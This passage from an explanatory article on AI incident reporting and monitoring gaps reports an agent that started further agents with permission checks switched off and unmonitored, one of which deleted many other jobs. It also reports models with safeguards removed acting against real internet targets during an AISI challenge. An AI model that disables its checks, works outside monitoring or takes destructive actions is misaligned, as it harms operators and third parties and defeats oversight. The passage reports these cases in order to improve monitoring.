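Faults in logging can hide this sort of problem for a long time. In another case from the August risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and none of this activity was monitored. People found out when one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs, according to rud.is. Anthropic thinks the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm that without a monitoring record.

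A developer can check for some of these faults with little effort by sending a known test request through every route each day and raising an alarm if the filter doesn't block it. The alarm has to run separately from the filter's log. On the contractor platforms, one setting disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests, so an empty log would have looked like good behaviour.

Incident counts can also mislead when used to compare products. Only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's threat report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. This is weak evidence that Fable's extra filters work, because Fable was on general release for only the last part of the period covered, and few people had access to Mythos. The report also includes only activity that Anthropic detected. Calculating a misuse rate would require the number of attempts on each model, including undetected ones.

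Some incidents happen during tests, so the number of attempts is known. In July 2026, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, or 8%, a model took action against real targets on the internet. Mythos 5, with its normal safeguards removed, took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber filters off, took the other two. The 8% applies only to that challenge and mix of models, and only repeating the test with the safeguards on could show what they would have prevented.
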